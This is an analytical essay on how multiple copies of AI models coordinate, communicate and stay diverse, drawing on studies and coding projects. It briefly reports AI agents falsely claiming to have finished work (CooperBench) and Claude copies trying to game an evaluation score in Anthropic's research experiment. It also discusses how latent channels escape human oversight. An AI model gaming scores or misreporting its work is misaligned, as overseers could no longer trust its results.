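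Passing on only part of a model's state, or translating it for a different model, is much less reliable. In the same test, Fu's released system showed no detectable transfer of the private facts. A third system, which relays 11 of a model's 36 layers, answered about 32% of the questions, compared with 23% with a mismatched cache. This favors exact copies, which need no translation, over the distilled workers in Patel's firm, which would need it.

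None of these teams had more than four members, and none worked on anything like a research project. Zou's agents could write at most 20,000 tokens on the hardest problems, and most of the benchmarks need far less. In larger teams, message size would become a problem. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) points out that each agent in such a chain passes on everything it received plus its own cache, so the hundredth message is a hundred times as long as the first. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that newer models such as Qwen3.5 keep part of their working memory outside the KV cache, so sending the cache alone is not enough for them.

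### Merging into one set of weights

Copies can pool their weight changes during training, as Hinton describes, even if they do so infrequently. Arthur Douillard and colleagues showed in 2023 that eight groups of chips could train one language model while combining their changes only once every 500 steps. But all eight were learning the same task, and they started each 500-step round from the same weights.

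Copies that spend weeks on different jobs would have to learn separately and merge later. Some evidence suggests that this can work for narrow skills. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues found in 2022 that adding up the changes from several separate training runs can give one model all the resulting skills, with some loss on each. Baquero and Brito mention a more recent method, by Gillespie (2026), for merging separately trained weights regardless of the order in which they arrive. It guarantees that every machine ends up with the same model, but not that this model can do what each of the originals could.

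Merging copies gets harder as their number grows. Suppose 1,000 copies each learn something different, and each lesson depends on a few weights that the other copies leave alone. Averaging the copies' weights shrinks every lesson to a thousandth of its strength. Adding the changes together keeps each lesson at full strength, but real lessons overlap, and if one copy raised a weight that another lowered, the result may suit neither. Nobody has shown that a company could use either method to merge a thousand copies of a research assistant that each know something as specific as why a particular three-week experiment failed.

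The company could instead train one model on all the copies' transcripts, which keeps the computation proportional to the number of copies. But a model that has trained only once on a remark may not be able to recall it when it is needed. Updating the weights also means that each working copy's cache was computed with the old ones, so the copy must either reread its context or continue with a cache that doesn't quite match the new weights. If 1,000 copies each have 100,000 tokens in context, rereading them all takes 100 million tokens per update.

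### What it costs to read everything

Even with perfect transmission, total reading grows with the square of the number of copies, as in the earlier example of daily summaries. Suppose 1,000 copies each write 10,000 tokens an hour and every copy reads everything. Together they write 10 million tokens an hour and read about 10 billion. Ma and colleagues put the longest context windows at about a million tokens, so each copy's window would fill in six minutes.

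Exchanging caches removes much of this work, because only the writer of a token computes its key and value. But it doesn't remove attention. Whatever a copy writes next, the model still has to compare each new token with every position in the context, including all those that came from other copies. Counting one comparison for each pair of positions, an hour of work needs:

| | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
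|---|---|---|
| Every copy reads all the text | 50 thousand trillion | 50 million trillion |
| Copies exchange caches perfectly | 50 trillion | 5 thousand trillion |

For 1,000 copies, perfect exchange cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of 1,000. Yet ten times as many copies still need 100 times as many comparisons, because ten times as many writers each have ten times as much to attend to. Some newer models avoid this quadratic growth in some of their layers by replacing the growing cache with a fixed-size state, but such a state cannot hold an unlimited number of reports without losing information.

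Storage is also a problem. For the model Baquero and Brito measured, a cache of 10 million tokens, or one hour of messages, takes up about 1.15 terabytes. Holding it would take fifteen of the 80-gigabyte chips that Zou and colleagues used, and any model that could do research would be far larger. Copies on the same machine could share one stored cache, which would reduce the memory they need but not the number of comparisons.

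The usual remedy is a hierarchy, with ten copies in a group, ten groups in a division, and ten divisions under one head. Every hour, each copy summarizes its work in 1,000 tokens. Each group leader condenses ten of these summaries into one of the same length, the division leaders and the head do the same with the summaries from the level below, and everyone reads the head's summary. This cuts the total reading from 10 billion tokens an hour to about 2.1 million.

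The head's summary, however, covers 1,000 copies in 1,000 tokens, or one token for each copy's hour of work. A good summarizer will pass on whatever is obviously important. The facts most likely to be lost are those that matter only in combination, like the two reports about the data loader, because neither looks important to someone who has seen only one. If each summary keeps a tenth of such details roughly at random, a given detail has a one in a thousand chance of reaching the head. If the two copies work in different divisions, the chance that the head sees both details is one in a million.

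Searching a shared log avoids some of this loss. If each copy reads 20,000 tokens of search results an hour, all the copies together read 20 million, and this total grows only in proportion to the number of copies. The copy that used the faulty loader could find the other's report in seconds if it had a reason to look.

### The case for a narrow channel

Patel explains his own doubt about exchanging internal states in a footnote to *What fully automated firms will look like*. He compares communication in tokens to an autoencoder, a neural network that has to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. The network can do this only by finding the patterns that matter, whereas a copy that sends its whole cache leaves the receiver to find them. Patel adds that the tokens needn't come from a human language.

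The argument for having the writer condense a report gets stronger as the number of readers grows. Suppose a copy spends 5,000 extra tokens of thought on cutting a 10,000-token report to 500. The company saves a net 4,500 tokens if the report has one reader, and about 9.5 million if it has 999.

No experiment has yet tested Patel's suggestion that the effort of condensing also produces better ideas. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* reports that sending only selected states from a cache largely preserves performance. But the system that relayed 11 of 36 layers lost most of the facts its receiver needed, so the outcome depends heavily on who selects what to send and how.

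Text also lets people see what the copies are telling each other. A KV cache leaves no transcript that a person can read, and *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of latent communication, recommends it only where developers can make the channel interpretable enough to find faults. An undetected fault can mislead the receiver. When Cheng and colleagues gave the receiver a cache containing the list of names from a different question, about 64% of its answers matched the wrong list. The channel had carried the list accurately, but the receiver had no way to tell that it belonged to another question.

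## What happens when more agents of the same model work together

Most groups of copies now in use exchange text and files. Each copy runs as an agent, taking an action such as editing a file, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Since 2025, researchers have varied the number of agents on a task and measured the results, and engineers have put dozens or hundreds of agents on a single piece of software. In the controlled studies, small teams often did no better than one agent. The engineers produced large programs, but in all three of the best-documented projects the agents interfered with each other's work until somebody divided the work differently.

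### One budget for one agent or several

The broadest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, alone and in four kinds of team. The members of a team worked separately, took instructions from a coordinating agent, debated each other, or had both a coordinator and some direct discussion. A team had the same maximum number of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer. This table gives the single agents' average success rate and the relative change for the worst and best kinds of team:

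| Tasks | One agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

The financial questions were easy to divide. One agent could read regulatory news, another could read the company's filings and a third could examine its operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences of steps. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting it. A team would assign one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did anything useful. Messages also used up much of the budget.

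Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, teams scored 0.3% below single agents. A team that matches one agent on the same budget has lost nothing by dividing the work and may finish sooner, so a near tie is a fairly good result for teams. In the teams that did worst on five of the six sets of tasks, members worked separately and a final agent joined their answers without checking them.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. In the two task sets that involved bug fixing and command-line work, this threshold matched the outcome for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. If it holds generally, better models will gain less from teamwork. This is partly arithmetic, since a team can add at most 10 percentage points when a single agent already solves 90% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues call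 the threshold their most robust finding, but the coefficient that best survives their strictest statistical test shows only that teams score higher on tasks where single agents score higher.

The study's evidence that overhead grows faster than headcount is weaker than its formula suggests. Kim and colleagues count turns (rounds of reasoning and response) and find that a team of n agents needs about 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724. Doubling a large team would then multiply turns by about 3.3, and ten agents would need 157 turns where one agent needs about seven. However, they fitted this curve to the averages of the different arrangements, so it mixes the effect of size with the effect of structure. Three agents took 11.4 turns when working separately and 26.1 when debating.

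In a smaller test, Kim and colleagues tried one, three, five, seven and nine agents with two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, debating teams peaked earlier and teams with a coordinator gained little after five. They attribute such peaks to the fixed token budget, because more agents exchange more messages and have fewer tokens left for thinking. A company that adds copies normally adds chips to run them on, so this particular limit may not apply to it. The budgets were also tiny, at about 4,800 tokens per task, or several pages of text.

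### More agents in one discussion

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, let the total amount of work grow with the team. They put one to eight copies of a model in a three-round discussion. Each copy read everything written so far and added a response, and the first copy wrote the final answer. The tasks were mostly exam questions in subjects such as philosophy and abstract algebra. The models were small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024.

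Adding agents never reliably improved the small models' accuracy. With the larger models, accuracy typically rose to a peak and then fell, which Li and colleagues describe as an inverted U. In one test on abstract algebra, the largest Qwen2.5 model scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. These figures are noisy because there were 17 questions per subject, each run three times. The peak amounts to six more correct answers out of 51 than with two agents, and four more than with eight. Accuracy fell further on logical reasoning, where the bigger Llama model dropped 27 points between one agent and eight.

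Longer discussions are harder for a model to read, which alone could explain the decline. To test this, Li and colleagues padded the discussions with neutral filler to make them equally long, and the peak remained. They conclude that coordination causes the decline. Another possible explanation is that mistaken arguments from seven other agents distract a model more than filler does.

The computation required grew with the square of the number of agents, because every agent reads everything. This could be avoided with a different discussion design. Li and colleagues cite work by Qian and colleagues in which agents passed messages only along a sparse network, and performance followed an S-shaped curve as the group grew to hundreds or thousands of agents.

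Li's agents also took turns, so no two worked at the same time. The experiment shows that having too many agents in a discussion can make the answer worse, but it has little bearing on a company whose copies each fix a different bug.

### Brooks's surgical team, with agents

Wu and colleagues tried Brooks's remedy for large teams on agents, after first testing the agents without it. In that first test, agents running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had fixed roles, such as architect and engineer, and built eight small web applications, with one to 32 agents on each. The average number of tokens per agent was lowest at around eight agents, which they call the empirical optimum.

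Average tokens per agent is an odd measure of efficiency. The total kept rising as the team grew, so a single agent always used the fewest tokens to build an application. An agent that does almost nothing lowers the average, and the measure doesn't account for how good the applications were. The rise in the average beyond eight agents is more informative. For the average to rise, each added agent must increase the total by more than the current average, so overhead per agent was growing.

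The surgical team in this study has a coordinator that divides up the application, assigns the parts to specialists and combines the results. Specialists talk to each other only when their parts depend on one another, so the number of communication channels grows in proportion to the team's size instead of the square of its size. This differs from Brooks's surgical team, in which the surgeon writes most of the code and the others assist.

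Wu and colleagues compared their surgical team with two existing systems on five web applications. The surgical team completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, which gives agents the roles found in a software company. But the surgical team used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long, so the extra computation may account for the difference. Claude Code, which they included as a single agent, completed 82.0% to the surgical team's 85.7%. Both used about the same number of tokens, but the surgical team took a third longer. Five applications are too few to distinguish those two percentages. Wu and colleagues also didn't vary the size of the surgical team, so their results don't show whether it scales better.

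### Two agents on one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two agents can change the same code at the same time, as programmers often have to. In each of its 652 tasks, the agents must add different features to the same open-source program. They work on separate copies of the code and can send each other messages, but can't see each other's changes. The testers then merge the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if both features work. The features are always compatible, although in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions conflict when merged.

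Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that added both features by itself.

The agents spent as much as a fifth of their steps on messages. Messaging reduced merge conflicts, but when Khatua and colleagues turned it off, the agents' success rate was statistically the same. Two agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write code that didn't fit together. In one case, they divided the lines correctly but never discussed the parameter values their code should use. Planning early helped agents avoid conflicts, which occurred in 29% of merges when an agent's first message contained a plan and in 52% otherwise.

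Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In another 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, sometimes despite reporting that it had finished. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as an unanswered question. The most common failure therefore came after a clear explanation. Sotala expected copies to understand each other well because they have the same concepts, but shared concepts were not enough to prevent this failure.

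Success fell further in a test with more agents, from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each agent adds another feature that has to work. A 68.6% success rate for two features corresponds to an 83% chance that each works, which would give 57% for three features and 47% for four. If instead each pair of agents has an independent chance of clashing, success would be 32% with three agents, which form three pairs, and 10% with four, which form six. The measured rates lie between the two predictions, so the difficulty of succeeding grew faster than the number of agents but more slowly than the number of pairs. The test covered only 46 tasks, though, and three features may be harder to fit into one program than two.

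These agents were unusually isolated from each other. Programmers can normally look at a colleague's latest changes and run the combined code before calling a job finished. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents need a way to check whether other agents have kept their promises.

### A compiler, a browser and a translation

In 2026, three software projects gave agents the shared code and tests that *CooperBench* withheld. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that translates the language C into machine instructions. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 build a web browser. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how copies of Claude translated an existing program, Bun, into the programming language Rust.

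| | C compiler | Browser | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | 16 | hundreds, up to 2,000 | about 64 |
| Duration | two weeks | about a week | 11 days |
| Size of the result | 100,000 lines | over 1 million lines | over 1 million lines |
| Unit of work | a failing test | a browser component | a source file |
| Main check | test suites and an existing compiler | a judge agent | the program's own test suite |

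Carlini's agents had no manager and no way to message each other. An agent claimed a task by putting a file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software Git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it fetched the others' changes, merged them with its own and uploaded the result. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

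This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because every agent could take a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the kernel of the Linux operating system, which is one enormous task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If it didn't, the agent could narrow down the search by moving some of those files back to GCC. This let the agents look for different bugs in different files.

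The GCC test is a good example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology. Before Carlini introduced it, the project could use only about one of its 16 agents at a time. Afterward it could use all 16, though only the tools had changed and the agents were no more capable. But the method required a working C compiler to compare with, and a project trying to make something new has no equivalent reference.

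Copying didn't remove onboarding here either. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, and in each one the agent started with no information about the code and spent a lot of time getting oriented. Carlini had the agents keep notes for later agents. Loading a saved state into every new copy would have reduced the reading somewhat, but a new session began about every ten minutes on average, so the state would soon have been out of date.

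The finished compiler could build a version of Linux that boots on three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most test suites. The programs it produced with every optimization on were less efficient than GCC's with every optimization off. Toward the end, new features and fixes frequently broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's limitations but did not fully succeed, and he thinks the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's ability. If so, more copies of Opus 4.6 would not have helped much.

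Cursor also began without managers, and its agents coordinated through shared files. According to Plushcap's summary of the company's post about the project, this caused bottlenecks and made the agents avoid risks. Cursor then introduced a hierarchy, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. According to a summary titled *FastRender*, one planner was responsible for the whole browser, and others for components such as page layout, styling and JavaScript. Browsers suit this arrangement because their components are fairly separate and follow published standards.

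According to a copy of Cursor's post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, hundreds of worker agents changed the same version of the code with few conflicts. So a hierarchy can keep conflicts rare among hundreds of agents. It is much less clear whether the agents were productive, because Cursor's figures are mostly lines of code and commits, which don't measure how much of the code was needed for the browser they were building.

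Bun, the program in the third project, runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Sumner, who created it, wanted to move it from Zig to Rust, a language that rules out many kinds of memory error. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files, and he estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year to rewrite it. He did it in 11 days with about 50 automated workflows, which he supervised himself. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was using his employer's model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

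Before translating anything, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Bun's usual patterns in Rust. Agents also went through the code to determine how long each piece of memory had to remain available. Every translating agent had the two resulting documents, so the agents didn't have to agree on conventions among themselves. After a trial with three files, Sumner started on all 1,448.

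Two minutes later, the agents were undoing each other's work. They shared one folder, and some used Git commands that set aside or discard everyone's unsaved changes. Giving each agent its own copy of the project would have filled the disk. Sumner banned the commands and split the agents into four groups of 16, with one copy of the project per group.

For every file, one agent wrote the translation, two others reviewed it and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers had the same weights as the translator, but they saw only the new code, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They found serious errors in code that looked plausible and compiled cleanly, such as memory that the program would have freed twice. So copies with different contexts can catch some of each other's mistakes. We can't tell from Sumner's account how many mistakes all three missed.

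Sumner's record of the project shows about 800,000 lines added on the first day, none of which worked yet. Most of the other ten days went into making the code compile, run and pass Bun's tests. Agents did much of this in parallel too, making 695 commits in the busiest hour. But the part that Sumner could divide simply by handing out files took only about a tenth of the project.

For the rest, he relied on Bun's test suite, which makes about a million individual checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version as it had tested the Zig one. A failing test gave an agent something to fix and a way to know when it had succeeded. Anthropic's coding tool has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his installation.

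### From these projects to research

None of these projects can be used to estimate λ, because nobody ran them again with fewer agents. Comparing them with each other gives only weak evidence, because they differ in more than team size. Bun's agents wrote about 1,400 lines of code per agent per day, compared with 450 for the compiler and 70 for the browser at its peak of 2,000 agents. The largest team has the lowest figure, as one would expect if returns diminish. But Bun's agents were translating existing code, a different model wrote the browser, and many of the browser's 2,000 agents may have run only part of the time.

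No human team worked under the same conditions. Sumner's year is an estimate, and a single agent writes code far faster than an engineer does, so the 11 days don't show that 64 copies lose less to coordination than 64 people. People might also have worked well in parallel if they'd had a million checks, a translation guide and one file each. The GitHub studies found that developers get less done when they edit each other's code, and Carlini's agents likewise made no headway while overwriting each other's fixes.

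The controlled studies used older models than the Bun project did. Kim's strongest models and the two leading ones in *CooperBench* came out in 2025, and Li's are older still. Bun's translators were a much newer model and worked together well once Sumner had changed the rules, which suggests that some of the failures in *CooperBench* may be temporary. But the translators also had better tools and work that was easier to divide, so the project doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

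The biggest gap is between engineering and research. A good test suite helps a manager by breaking the project into pieces that agents can work on separately and letting each agent check whether its piece is right. Carlini and Sumner could get such tests because the correct behavior was already known. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed Carlini's compiler and identified rewriting and translation as work that AI is now automating, while design becomes more important.

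Some AI research is close to this kind of engineering. For example, an agent trying to train a model of a given quality with less computation can measure whether a change helped. Agents could test hundreds of changes at once, but combining them is harder, because two changes that each save 5% of the computation may save nothing together. Carlini had a small version of this problem when pairs of kernel files worked separately but failed together. With 1,000 promising changes there are 499,500 pairs to check, and each check may take hours or weeks if it requires a training run instead of a compilation. Other research has no clear measure of success, and somebody first has to decide what to test.

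### The experiment Trammell proposes

Trammell suggests measuring the returns to more agents directly. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficient to train. They would compare how far each group gets in a fixed period. The ceiling is roughly where additional agents mostly duplicate work or add coordination overhead. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how quickly the ceiling can rise, which in Trammell's model helps determine whether automated research keeps accelerating.

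None of the studies or projects above carried out this experiment. Kim, Li and Khatua varied the number of agents, but used at most nine, on tasks with known answers. Wu used up to 32 agents but counted tokens. Carlini, Cursor and Sumner ran bigger projects without systematically varying the number of agents.

As Trammell points out, the experiment would have to separate the loss from working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A larger group gets further in the same time and so meets harder problems, which makes its extra members look less useful than they are. Suppose that β is 1 in Jones's equation and λ is 0.5. If one agent makes training 1.1 times as efficient during the test, 100 agents would achieve ten times the gain and make training twice as efficient. Measured in doublings, that is only 7.3 times as much progress, which would give an estimate of 0.43 for λ.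 With 10,000 agents, the estimate would drop to 0.35, and this decline could be mistaken for an approaching ceiling even though λ is constant.

Researchers may do better to fix the size of the improvement and measure how long each group takes to reach it. If one agent needs 100 hours to make training 10% more efficient and 100 agents need ten hours, λ is 0.5 over that range whatever the value of β, because both have solved problems of the same difficulty. If 1,000 agents also need ten hours, the group has probably reached its ceiling. Each group would have to start from the same code without seeing what the others had found, and the researchers would need several runs at each group size, since one lucky discovery could determine the result of a short run.

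The result would also depend on how chips are allocated. If each added agent comes with its own chips for experiments, the test measures the losses from coordination and from steps that must happen in sequence. If every group gets the same number of chips regardless of its size, larger groups also wait longer for experiments, which will lower the exponent. A company deciding how to divide new chips between running more copies and running more experiments would want both figures.

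Even a careful result from NanoGPT would probably be too optimistic about the largest models. A small model trains quickly, so agents can complete many rounds within the test, whereas training runs that last months would leave time for very few.

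## How alike copies are in practice, and whether variety can be restored

Carlini, Cursor and Sumner didn't record how often their agents made the same mistake or had the same idea. Sumner's reviewers showed only that copies don't share every blind spot. To measure how much they share, researchers have mostly used exam questions and short writing tasks, where they can compare thousands of answers. Anthropic has also studied copies doing research.

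### How many judges thirty copies are worth

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured the effective number for teams of up to 30 copies. Most teams ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on two multiple-choice exams and a set of math problems where the answer could be any number. Each copy first answered alone, then revised its answer twice. In debating teams, the copies read each other's answers before revising. In control teams, each copy saw only its own earlier answer or answers to unrelated questions.

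The effective-number formula takes the correlation r between two copies as given. Bertalanič and Fortuna let it depend on the size of the team, N:

r = c / N^β

The parameter c sets how similar the copies are, and β sets how fast that similarity falls as the team grows. At β = 0, the similarity stays constant and the effective number can never exceed 1/c. With β between 0 and 1, the effective number of a large team grows roughly as N^β, so at β = 0.25, doubling the effective number takes 16 times as many copies. The effective number grows in proportion to team size only if β is 1 or more.

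On the math problems, c was 0.57 and β about 0 for debating copies. For copies that reread only their own answers, c was 0.34 and β about 0.25. Those values give these effective numbers, although the last two rows go far beyond the 30 copies in the experiment:

| Copies | Debating | Rereading their own answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 | 93 |

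Much of the growth in the right-hand column probably comes from different wrong answers, so it is less encouraging than it looks. Starting a third copy can't make two copies that never communicate less alike, so for them r shouldn't depend on N. It appears to fall as N grows because the measure depends on how many distinct answers a team gives, and a bigger team gives more of the rare wrong ones. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether each answer was right, the effective number hit a ceiling with or without debate.

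On the multiple-choice exams, the copies varied little even when they answered alone. The ceiling was below 1.2, so 30 copies gave barely more variety than one.

This measure counts agreement on the right answer as sameness, so a team of copies that always answered correctly would have an effective number of 1. This is probably part of why the ceiling falls as models improve. Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, got 87% of one exam right on its own, and five debating copies of it had an effective number of 1.02. The low number means that four of the copies were unnecessary, not that the team was bad at the exam.

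Debating made the teams no more accurate than rereading did. On the math problems, a single copy got about 10% right, and teams got 26% to 28% with either method. The gain came from taking a second look, not from seeing other copies' answers.

A company can at least find its ceiling by testing small teams. Bertalanič and Fortuna estimated parameters from teams of two, three and five, then used them to predict the efficiency of teams of 7 to 30. The average error was 5.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 12% or less for two other models.

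### Different models share mistakes too

A company whose copies are too alike could add other models, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

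Buying from different companies made little difference in the first collection. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, pairs from the same developer gave the same wrong answer only 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more. By the regression in Kim, Garg and colleagues, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. This rises to about 74% if both models' accuracy is one standard deviation above average. The most accurate models, which a company would most want to combine, therefore make the most similar mistakes.

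Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong options are tempting to people and models alike, and when the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. Faulty answer keys would make agreement rise with accuracy, as it does in the data. Without human test-takers for comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the 60% is peculiar to language models.

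The study also simulated a job market, where mixing models had a clearer benefit. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If all the firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% got none. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% would have got none. If the applicants were research ideas, a mixed group of models would try most of the ideas that any one of them would reject, but about a fifth of all the ideas would still go untried, including some that deserved to be rejected.

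### Whether copies have the same ideas

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics and found only about 200 distinct ones per topic. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is long out of date, but newer models still repeat ideas.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They turned every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how similar pairs of responses were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the models.

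To interpret a score of 0.8, we need to know how two different ideas would score. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differ. For example, a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief are both short metaphors about time. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so the answers still repeat ideas after this correction, though much less than the raw scores suggest.

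Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each of 750 new metaphors compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The metaphors used 37 different comparisons in all, but 26 appeared only when a model listed several metaphors instead of giving one. If research ideas behave the same way, a thousand copies that each propose their best idea will miss much of what one copy could have listed.

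People also compare time to a river, so a fair test needs human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them. A 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim, Garg and colleagues, provides better evidence. It found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

### Nine copies on one research problem

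The most direct evidence about research comes from Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

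Each copy had its own workspace, posted its findings to a shared forum and could download the others' code. Each also started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as trying tools for examining a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight than others.

A second team of nine started without these directions and soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, says that this team made much less progress but still scored almost three times the human result. That puts its score a little below 0.69, compared with 0.97 for the team with directions. Wen and colleagues also sorted every idea into one of eleven families and tracked how evenly the copies were spread among them. The spread collapsed quickly in the team without directions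 but not in the other.

This is a large gain from very little intervention, but there was only one team of each kind, so some of it may be luck. The directions also came from people who knew the field, so they may have helped by being good hints as well as by being different. Since both teams shared their findings, the experiment can't show whether the undirected copies converged because they began with the same preferences or because they imitated each other's early successes.

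Wen and colleagues tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, instead of handing out directions themselves, and the results were much worse. The pool was heavily skewed toward self-training and a few other approaches, and further rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew without removing it. Many of the ideas also sounded good but failed in practice, and copies that had committed to them wasted compute. This doesn't rule out using a copy as a manager, since the researchers didn't ask Claude for vague directions like their own, but the directions it assigned could be no more varied than the ones it came up with.

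The researchers also found that sharing findings through keyword search or a dedicated search tool worked less well than putting everyone's findings into each copy's workspace, where a copy could come across results it wouldn't have known to look for. These comparisons come from development runs, not full experiments, but they suggest that copies with different directions can share a great deal without converging.

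An automatic score made this arrangement easier. Copies could tell from the score when an idea was bad, so the team didn't depend on a reviewer with the same weights. Some copies tried to game the score, and Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these attempts. The best method scored 0.94 on new math tasks and 0.47 on new coding tasks. A different method, which had scored 0.78 on the original problem, brought no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

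In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic had Claude agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in AI models. The agents mostly settled on methods from the research literature. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique. Yet the agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their work. When a good method already exists and every attempt gets a score, refining that method may help more than trying many others.

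The technical paper on this work, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), reports that starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. This is some evidence that the directions in the first experiment helped because they differed from one another, and not because people had written them. The evidence is weak, though, because the tasks were different.

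### Prompts, roles, temperature and isolation

Assigning directions changes only a copy's context. So do several other remedies, but none of them has a comparable result in its favor.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five ways of rewording the request for a metaphor. One told the model to think of what most language models would write and then do something else. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase small enough to be chance. So rewording makes copies less likely to choose the favorite, but it hasn't clearly given them more ideas. In the earlier example with ten favorites, making the favorites less likely would help a team of 100 copies but do almost nothing for a team of 10,000, which finds all 200 ideas anyway.

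Giving copies different roles has had similarly limited success. In the group discussions that Li and colleagues studied, the model made up a personality, expertise and core beliefs for each copy. When the researchers removed these traits, one at a time and then all together, accuracy changed but still rose and then fell as the team grew. The traits therefore didn't remove the limit on useful team size.

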